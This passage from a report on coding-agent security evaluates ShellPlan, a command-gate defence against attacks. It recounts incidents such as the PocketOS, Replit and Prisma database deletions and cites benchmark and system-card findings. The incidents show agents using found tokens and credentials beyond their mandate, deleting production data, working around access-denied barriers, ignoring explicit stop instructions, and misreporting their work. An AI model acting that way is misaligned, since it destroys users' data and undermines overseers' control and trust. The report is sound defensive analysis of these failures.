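2. It checks the plan. For 20 common utilities, it has a specification of the permitted options and the number of file names each program may receive. The sorting program's specification leaves out the option to save a file, for example. ShellPlan also checks a project's git settings, which could otherwise make git start another program.
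3. It expands variables and wildcards itself, then checks the finished arguments again. If a file name has turned into a forbidden option, the program doesn't start.
4. It asks the operating system to start each program with the approved list of arguments. No shell interprets the text again, and ShellPlan leaves any sandbox in place.

Li proved that ShellPlan starts only programs from the approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. A second proof shows that those programs can write only to certain files. This second proof assumes that the 20 utilities follow their specifications and that the computer's own programs and settings are trustworthy.

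Li compared ShellPlan with no gate, Roo Code's gate, and a language model acting as a judge. Ten models attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks under each setup.

| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | About 6 seconds |
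| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

ShellPlan blocked every attack but also interfered most with legitimate work, partly because 40 of the 100 harmless runs deliberately included requests for syntax it doesn't support. On the 60 standard development runs, the models completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without it.

ShellPlan mainly reduced task completion for weaker models, which were less able to rewrite a command after it was refused. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard runs with or without ShellPlan. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless runs with it, compared with 33 without it. Nobody was available to approve refused commands in this test. In ordinary use, some of these failures would become approval prompts, which would bring back the problem of users approving commands without paying attention.

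Li's 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate against ShellPlan extends to 4.1% because it is based on only 90 runs. ShellPlan also admitted none of the 4,174 attacks in the main collection, but Li built both the defence and the tests. Li's first two audits of ShellPlan's code found 14 security faults, and the third found an unusual arrangement of files that still let a command change git's settings.

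### What ShellPlan doesn't cover

Real agents use more of Bash than ShellPlan supports. Li replayed recorded sessions of agents working on real programming problems. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only commands from one collection but none of the 108 from OpenHands, an agent that began every command by changing directory. Directory changes and one program for numbering lines accounted for about 90% of the refusals, so a small extension to support them could let ShellPlan admit many more commands.

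Tests are harder to control because they are themselves programs. When Li permitted a test runner, 44 of 398 admitted commands had forbidden effects, all from running tests. ShellPlan can make sure the test runner starts with the approved arguments, but it can't control what the project's tests do. Malicious code hidden in a test suite, as in the *Trojan Horse* experiments, could still run.

Li didn't try to stop an approved command from reading private files outside the project. In the shop, a permitted read command could still bring a password into the model's context. When Codex started, it ran a program named in the project's git settings before the model had proposed any command, so a command gate had nothing to check.

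*Shall We Approve?*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an alternative called Caper that judges a command by its effects. Caper runs the command in a sandbox that can return to its earlier state, sends a report of what happened to a separate reviewer, and then keeps or undoes the changes. In a benchmark where permitted tools contained hidden harmful code, 7.8% of cases ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the matching safe tasks. It can catch a malicious test that a text checker would miss, but only if the harmful behaviour appears during the trial run.

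### Convenience or security boundary

Several vendors describe their text rules as a convenience. Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that the editor's allow list is not a security guarantee. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns as protection against accidents, and point out that a ban on the agent's file-reading tool doesn't stop a shell command from reading the same file.

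There is a good case for keeping the rules on those terms, because they are fast and stop commands written in the expected way. In all 56 of Li's control trials, the gates allowed ordinary permitted commands and stopped ordinary forbidden ones. Allow rules also spare users from prompts about routine work, which matters because Anthropic's testers became less careful as prompts accumulated.

A developer may rely on a deny rule to contain an attacker and give the agent more access as a result, which is dangerous because the shell still runs under the developer's account. The rule might usefully stop the shop's assistant from deleting files with the usual command, but one command that it misses can reach everything the developer can.

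ShellPlan comes closer to a real boundary for a narrow job, such as reading the shop's server logs with its 20 specified utilities. Even then, the developer would have to keep passwords out of reach some other way. For an agent that also installs software and runs tests, text rules are better used to decide when to interrupt the developer, while the operating system and the database limit what a command can do if the rules miss it.

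## How agents damage production systems when nobody attacks them

Agents also run destructive commands that no outsider suggested. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software to car-rental businesses. This is the easiest of the accidental losses to follow because the founder and the hosting company both published accounts.

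### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes the following sequence of events, which happened while he was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage in which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a database's files.
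3. To delete a volume, it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for his sites.
4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The backups that Crane could see disappeared too. He says it took nine seconds.

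The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

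The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane doesn't state the date, but he wrote on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he puts it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main events, including the request and the token on Crane's machine. The two accounts differ on the details below.

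| Question | Crane, the day after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Everything, because Railway has no way to limit a token | Everything in the account, because it was the broadest of several types |
| Why was there no way to undo the deletion? | The API deletes a volume at once | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API didn't |
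| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the volume and deleted them with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site |
| Did the data come back? | Railway couldn't say after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

Railway is right that narrower token types existed. A project token works for only one project, and a developer can restrict it further to one environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

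Crane still has a point. The script tokens Railway describes differ in which projects they can reach, but Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict them to particular operations, such as changing a web address. A staging token should have failed on the production volume. But if Crane needed to manage the production site's addresses, even a project token might have been able to delete that site's database.

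The reports about the data conflict mainly because they were written at different times. Crane published his post while Railway was still investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message of 27 April, in which he says Railway had recovered the data. Only Railway states explicitly that all of it came back, but Crane doesn't mention any missing data. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost about three days of normal service but no data permanently.

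Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and after the deletion Crane's dashboard showed none. Railway also keeps off-site copies for events such as a data-centre fire, whether or not a customer has set up backups, but Crane had no way of knowing that weekend whether he could recover his data from one of them.

Railway then made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*). It now also delays deleting backups, and has promised to review how users choose a token. Crane had alerted the company within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left ample time to undo the deletion.

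Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong part of a permitted project, so his claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### Replit and the code freeze

A similar loss had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a service where users build applications by chatting with an agent. Fortune reported, mostly from his social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the production system was supposed to change.

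Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and had improved its system for restoring earlier versions. It was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

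The separation is probably the most useful of these changes. The freeze failed because the agent could still write to the live database, and a different instruction would not have removed that access. The PocketOS agent also reached production while working on a task in staging.

### A comparison command that emptied a database

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database on Supabase. The agent could run commands and fix problems in the database's structure without asking. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post, so this is one person's account.

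The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. A project records each structural change in a file called a migration. Prisma can empty a disposable database, called a shadow database, and replay these files in it to compare the result with the structure the project should have.

The agent ran a comparison and gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied the database and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about the tools the site covered. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

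The problem would have been hard to catch by reading the command. Its name contains "diff", which usually means a comparison that changes nothing, and the damage came from a valid address in the wrong place. A deny list of words such as "drop" and "delete" would not have blocked it. Antipov recommends asking for confirmation before any Prisma migration command. The developer would then have seen this command before it ran, but would still have had to notice the misplaced address.

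It was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources. A human could have made the same mistake, but the agent had permission to act on a live database while nobody was checking.

### Two losses with a disputed cause

Some widely reported cases are much less certain. In October 2026 the Swedish television channel TV4 postponed a season of *The Challenge Sverige* to 2027, five weeks before its premiere, because the finished edit was gone. The newspaper Aftonbladet cited anonymous sources who said the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the season.

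TV4 denies this. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the channel investigated and blamed "the human factor". According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, TV4's own news department repeated the story about the agent before its programme director called it untrue. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* notes that nobody has said what the supposed agent's task was.

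The present evidence does not justify counting this as an agent failure. The failed backup matters regardless of who deleted the files. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again.

Amazon disputes a Financial Times report about a service interruption but accepts that an AI tool was involved. The Standard summarises the report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

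Amazon replied that user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, caused the outage, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports a spokesperson's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user configures it differently. GeekWire notes that the original article already included Amazon's main defence.

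The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. The Decoder quotes a narrower statement, that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, so something may have gone wrong elsewhere in the company.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The role allowed its holder to delete the environment, and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to do so. Amazon is correct that an engineer with the same role could have deleted it too, but an engineer might not have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which helps in either case because a second person must approve before any person or tool gets in.

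### Overeager actions inside OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the agents its employees use and has published examples of their mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

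In another case, a user had asked an agent only to keep a job running on a remote machine. When the job couldn't read its files in the cloud, the agent searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job.

In each of these cases, as with PocketOS, the agent met an obstacle, such as a missing name or a credential that didn't work, and got past it by using access the user hadn't offered for that purpose. A person might have stopped to ask. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish and partly to a habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

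The system card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved this way more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although the absolute rate stayed low. OpenAI suspects that the newer model's persistence is partly responsible. Persistence makes a model more useful on long tasks, but it also gives the model more chances to get around a restriction.

### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane presents this reply as a written confession. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, also treats it as a revealing account of what went wrong.

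The model wrote its apology the way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the context contained the rules, the deletion and a question from an upset user. A model can produce a convincing apology from that material regardless of why it deleted the volume.

One rule quoted in the reply is never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a git command, so the model may not have connected the rule with what it was doing. It may also have noticed the rule and disregarded it, or lost track of it. The reply describes a plain violation, which is the answer the question invited, and doesn't show which of these happened.

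Agents also get facts wrong when they describe their own actions. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he then restored it himself. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. In another of OpenAI's internal examples, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra in coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports.

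An investigator would do better to start with the harness's command log and the hosting company's request records. At PocketOS, those are enough to establish which token the agent used and what it deleted. The model's reasoning before it acted is also more useful than an explanation written afterwards, though it may omit incriminating information. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include such information in its reasoning.

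The "confession" can still suggest things to check. For example, it mentions an assumption that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, which Crane could check against how his environments were set up. Guccione's conclusion that this was a failure of access control is also sound, but the token is better evidence for it than the confession.

### How often it happens

There is no reliable count of these accidents. The largest collection among the sources here is Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which draws on more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Cyera judged 344 cases to be verified and relevant to businesses, and 188 of those involved no outside attacker.

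Cyera sells products for securing agents, and its collection depends on what people chose to make public. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period, so the 188 cases don't give an incident rate. They also don't show that accidents are more common than attacks. A developer notices a missing database immediately and may well post about it, but may never find out that a key was stolen.

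### Measuring overeager actions

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents more systematically in *Overeager Coding Agents*, giving them ordinary tasks with a trap nearby and recording whether they did anything the user hadn't authorised. The researchers counted an action as unauthorised if it changed something outside the task's scope or read a sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys.

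In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, .env.old, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent deletes the two files that are obviously rubbish and asks about the rest. In the researchers' example, three of the four agent products deleted the credentials.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios by hand and generated variations by changing the wording, files, distractions and traps. They then checked each variation against cautious, moderate and overeager scripts. They kept a scenario only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided, and an agent could finish the task without setting off any. This left 500 scenarios.

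The agents ran in containers. The researchers logged shell commands, calls to the harness's own file tools and every change to the files, then applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had triggered a trap. They did about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. The table shows the three models tested in all four products.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
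|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The three harnesses that the researchers call permissive had overeager rates between 5.4% and 27.7%. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so asking first didn't obviously make it less useful, although it had twice as long for each task.

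Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness's permission policy matters more than the model, whereas the model mattered more in the *Trojan Horse* experiments with hidden malicious code. The results are compatible because spotting malicious code depends heavily on the model's judgement, while a harness can pause before an unrequested deletion even if the model doesn't flag it. But the four harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, so the experiment can't prove that asking for permission first caused the whole difference in their results.

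OpenHands wasn't better at everything. In a repeat of the experiment, it overstepped in 20% of cleanup runs, compared with 8% for Claude Code. Each figure is based on only a few dozen runs.

### What happened when the user stated the limits

Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent exactly what it may do. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a block of text headed "Scope of consent", and ran them all with Claude Code.

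| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the scope stated | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The study's most striking result, a rise from 0% to 17.1%, came from running GLM-4.6, another company's model, inside Claude Code. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate started above zero and rose by 11.9 percentage points.

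The effect was also much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, files and traps varied at the same time. GLM-4.6 overstepped only 2.6 points more often when the prompt didn't mention scope than when it stated the limits. A difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers describe the 76 pairs as a sensitive group, so the larger figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical user's gain.

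The researchers saw the finding mainly as a warning about benchmarks. Real users seldom list the limits on what an agent may do, but if a test does, the agent can pass by matching its actions against the list, without working out what the user would want.

### Why these aren't rates for ordinary work

Every scenario contained a trap, such as the only copy of a password mixed in with junk, and the researchers kept only scenarios that could separate a careful agent from a careless one. Most everyday tasks contain no such trap, so these results don't show that Claude Code oversteps in a quarter of normal sessions.

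The researchers also switched off the permission gates to see what the agents would do by themselves. In normal use, Claude Code might have asked the user about some of these actions, or auto mode's classifier might have blocked them.

The rate also counts small and serious oversteps equally. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in Claude Code but set off only 14 of the traps the researchers rated critical. GLM-4.6 set off 39, although its overall rate was less than half as high. The critical traps would matter more to someone worried about losing a database.

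The fixed scoring rules flagged somewhat too many runs as overeager. In a sample of 50 runs, they flagged 25, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those. The six false alarms came from one category with a faulty rule. The reviewers found no overeager runs that the rules had missed.

### Newer models

The models in that study are no longer the latest. OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, but every task could be completed safely. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

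| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

That is a large improvement in two months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. But these are a developer's tests of its own product, and the workplace test didn't involve shells or production databases.

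Another test in the system card, closer to what happened at PocketOS, measures whether the agent respects a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI says that most of these situations had low stakes and that its other safeguards, which were off during the test, would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, 19% is a high rate for an agent that can read a developer's files and may find a token there.

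OpenAI warns that a score of zero in a test doesn't show that a model will respect every limit elsewhere. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. Claude Opus 5, the model in the Prisma case, is also newer than any model Qu and colleagues tested.

### What written rules achieve

Written rules reduce overeager actions. OpenAI's approval policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. The policy made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which already behaved better without it. Developers should tell agents what they may touch and when to ask, since this takes almost no effort.

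Developers can train some of that caution into the model instead of putting it in the prompt. For earlier models, OpenAI added cautious instructions to its test of whether an agent overwrites a user's work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally well at finishing the task without overwriting anything. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called it scary to see performance going backwards in this area. The result could also mean that the old instructions had helped prevent overwrites.

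Instructions can also increase overreach. OpenAI noticed more of it when a system prompt emphasised persistence. A developer who tells an agent never to give up and also to respect every restriction leaves it to choose between the two whenever something blocks its task.

An agent can disobey even an unambiguous instruction. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Cursor's staff attributed that incident to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

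A rule about production data also depends on the model recognising production data. If the agent's explanation to Crane is right, it took the volume for part of staging. In the Prisma case, the agent passed the live database to a tool as a disposable one. An instruction to ask before touching production might not have helped in either case, because the agent may not have known that it applied.

The same could happen when the shop's owner asks for disk space. The assistant could mistake the maintenance script's target for a test database and delete data without asking first. If the developer gave the script a login that works only on the test database, the same mistake would not delete anything the shop needs.

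## Keeping credentials away from the model and limiting what they allow

A developer can limit a credential's scope, meaning what it permits, and its custody, meaning who can read it. A login that works only on the test database is limited in scope, so it would protect the shop's orders even if the assistant could read the password. Scope and custody are easy to confuse, and a developer may move the administrator's password into a vault but leave it with full access.

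In *Securing non-human identities*, Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley compare a credential to a passport and the policy on its use to a visa. Storing a credential securely doesn't change what the policy lets its holder do. The table applies this distinction to the shop.

| Who can read the database password | With an administrator's powers | With read access to deliveries only |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | A leak or a bad query can destroy the database | A leak exposes delivery records |
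| Only a separate program | The assistant can't leak the password, but its bad query can still destroy the database | The assistant can't leak the password, and its bad query can only read deliveries |

### How a brokered call works

A broker is a program that holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. Kenney and colleagues describe Corvic Security Vault, a broker for web services. A call to GitHub goes through it in four steps.

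1. A developer stores a GitHub token in the vault as part of a connector, a record that also names the one host meant to receive the token.
2. The agent gets the connector's name but not the token. Its code prepares an ordinary request with no credential in it.
3. The request leaves the agent's process and reaches a trusted proxy, a program that forwards network traffic. If the request is going to the declared host, the proxy adds the token.
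4. GitHub checks the token and answers, and the agent receives the answer.

If instructions in a malicious README lead the agent to send the same request to an attacker's server, the proxy doesn't add the credential. The proxy has to run outside the agent's process because an agent can often read whatever that process holds. For this reason, Claude Code's file-reading tool could reach Anthropic's key on build servers.

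Corvic's vault adds credentials as web headers, which a database login doesn't use, so the shop would need a different broker. A tool that looks up delivery dates could serve as that broker if it ran as a separate service and held the database password under its own account on the server. If the service ran under the developer's account, the assistant's shell could read the password from the service's settings file.

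### The vault experiment

Kenney and colleagues work for the company that makes the vault they tested. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments in its sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, a source of economic data. They decided in advance what a secure result would be for each of 16 probes, and all 16 passed.

Most of the probes looked for credentials where an agent might find them. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables matched a known credential format, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, came back with no credentials. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it carried no key, so the vault had not sent the GitHub token there either.

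A sandbox with no network connection would also have passed many of these probes, so the researchers confirmed that an authenticated call to GitHub worked.

The call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address and returned an error saying the key was missing. All 16 probes could still pass because nothing leaked and the researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked. But the evidence that the vault can log in to a service while hiding the credential comes from a single working connector.

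The researchers did not test cases where a permitted host redirects a request to another address or where an attacker controls the permitted host. They also searched for credentials partly by format, as secret scanners do, so they could have missed one with an unusual format.

### Hidden credentials with too much power

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact. The scores are their own judgements, not measurements. The table shows five of them.

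| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too many privileges | 20 | 15 |

The last threat's score falls by the smallest proportion of the eight, because having a proxy add the token to requests doesn't stop a token that can delete a project from doing so. By that reasoning, the score could have stayed at 20.

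A vault also has its own login, which can leak. n8n, a platform for automating work between services, stores their passwords and keys in encrypted form. The Hacker News' *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed Live Instances to Credential Theft* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 4,576 n8n tokens in public GitHub commits. Of the 896 n8n installations GitGuardian could reach, 321 accepted at least one of the tokens.

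The encryption doesn't help much against an intruder with a sufficiently privileged token. n8n has to decrypt a stored password whenever an automated job needs it, so the intruder can create a new job that uses the password without reading it. GitGuardian demonstrated this in its own test installation. It checked only whether the tokens worked on live installations, so an intruder may be able to do more on some of the 321 installations than on others.

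### Dividing the shop's administrator role

The shop's developer can replace the assistant's administrator login with roles that have fewer permissions. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create three such roles as follows, then give each a different password.

```sql
-- Reading: questions about orders
CREATE ROLE shop_read LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, status, total) ON orders TO shop_read;
GRANT SELECT ON deliveries TO shop_read;

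-- Narrow writing: support tickets
CREATE ROLE shop_write LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, message), UPDATE (status) ON tickets TO shop_write;
GRANT INSERT ON reply_drafts TO shop_write;

-- Migration: changes to the database's structure
CREATE ROLE shop_migrate LOGIN;
GRANT CREATE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_migrate;
ALTER TABLE orders OWNER TO shop_migrate;
```

With `shop_read`, the assistant can count the orders waiting to ship, but a query for customers' addresses fails. With `shop_write`, it can read a ticket, save a draft reply and mark the ticket as answered, but neither role can delete rows.

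The migration role is different because it owns the table (the developer would repeat the last line for the other tables). PostgreSQL has no separate permission for dropping a table, so only the table's owner, the schema's owner or a superuser can do it. The developer should therefore keep the `shop_migrate` password off the assistant's server and use it only for planned changes. The script that deletes expired orders also needs its own login, with access to only the tables it cleans.

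These grants limit operations, tables and columns, but not the number of rows. With `shop_write`, one bad command could still mark every ticket as answered. Row-level security would restrict which rows the command could change, unless the role is exempt from it, as Supabase's `service_role` is.

The division also works less well if the harness keeps both connections open in one session. A malicious ticket that arrives through `shop_write` could then lead the model to look up order totals through `shop_read` and put them in a draft reply. It is safer to open only the connection that the current task needs.

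### Limits on tokens

Cloud services usually accept tokens instead of database passwords. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Some providers let customers restrict a fixed API key, so *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, is too sweeping when it warns that these keys give broad access with no finer control. The restriction is easy to skip, however. The table shows the main ways to limit what a token allows.

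| Restriction | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | Use of an old copy | Anything the token permits before it expires |
| One audience (the service meant to accept it) | Use on other services | Every permitted operation on that service |
| One project or environment | A staging token working on production | Damage within that project or environment |
| Particular operations | Deletion with a token meant for reading | Misuse of the permitted operations |
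| Proof of possession, in which each request also needs a private key | Use of a copied token without the key | Misuse by an agent that can use the key |

Separate identities for staging and production protect against an agent's mistakes as well as credential theft. An agent whose token works only on staging can't delete a production volume by mistake, the way the PocketOS agent did with a token for the whole account. The two environments also need separate credential files, because an agent that can read both sets of credentials can use either.

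A short credential lifetime is the weakest of these limits against a fast attacker. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's AI agent found an application's secret on public GitHub, used it to log in to Microsoft's cloud, and began taking data from a key vault five minutes after starting its search. When some requests failed because they used the wrong API version, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

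A token that lasted an hour would have given the agent plenty of time. The attacker could also exchange the leaked secret for new tokens, so shorter-lived tokens would not have shut the attacker out. Limiting which vault entries the application could read would have reduced the loss however fast the attack was.

Automatic revocation can help when a provider recognises its own tokens. Hutchings and colleagues explain that Cloudflare cancels a token when GitHub reports finding it in a public repository. An ordinary database password has no marking to show who issued it, and only the shop can cancel it.

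### The gap between an agent's task and its powers

Developers should compare an agent's mandate with its effective authority, two terms from *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026). The mandate is what the agent's instructions and the organisation's policies authorise. The effective authority is everything the agent can make happen with its tools, credentials and network access, except what controls reliably block.

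In one example, three developers on a team had turned off their agents' approval prompts to work faster. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a table, on production systems. Each command targeted a temporary table that the developer had just created and intended to rebuild. The reviewers found that both commands were authorised and that no production data was lost.

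However, nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from an important one. If a security team had investigated the two alerts and closed them as harmless, the agents could still have dropped any other table. An alarm for DROP TABLE would also miss other kinds of problems, such as an agent copying a credential.

A CVE number, such as CVE-2025-59333, identifies a publicly disclosed flaw in a product, so users can check whether their version is affected and install the fix. In the debugging case, the agents, the database and the credentials could all have worked as intended. The weakness came from how the team had combined them, so there was no faulty version to list or update to install.

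Salomon and colleagues propose keeping a record of each such gap, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. A gap qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It lasts beyond a single session.
- It applies to a kind of task that the organisation expects the agent to do.
- The agent can cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond the mandate, lacks a required check, or would leave too little evidence to trace.

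The record stays open until someone narrows the access, adds the missing control or formally accepts the risk for a fixed period. The recommendation for the debugging team is read-only access to production by default, with temporary extra access when a task needs it and separate authorisation before any change to the database's structure. The team would then retest all three developers' setups to confirm that the agents could no longer drop a production table unchecked.

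This is a position paper from a company that develops security technology for coding agents, and the records behind the example are confidential. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that excessive access is not a new kind of risk, and they have not yet tested whether their records lead people to close more of these gaps. Comparing an assistant's job with its access is useful even without the new name. The shop's developer could note in one line that the assistant is there to answer questions about orders but is also able to delete all of them.

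### When another credential is within reach

The assistant can do anything that any credential within its reach permits, so the `shop_read` role protects the shop only if the assistant can't find a broader login, such as the administrator login in the maintenance script's settings file.

NordLayer, which sells network security products, has collected cases where agents found such credentials. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant then read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

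Another NordLayer case involved Confluence, Atlassian's service for shared documents. A restriction on one way to reach the documents failed because the agent had access to another credential.

According to Scalekit's *Confluence MCP vs Confluence API for AI Agents (2026)*, an agent can use an API token with Atlassian's MCP server only if an administrator has enabled this. Confluence's ordinary API accepts tokens without that step. Turning off token access to the MCP server therefore doesn't cancel the tokens, and one left in a settings file still works with the ordinary API.

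The MCP server has 12 tools for Confluence, while the ordinary interface also covers attachments, page restrictions and the administration of whole document spaces. Banning only the MCP server could therefore push a persistent agent to use the ordinary interface, which gives it more access.

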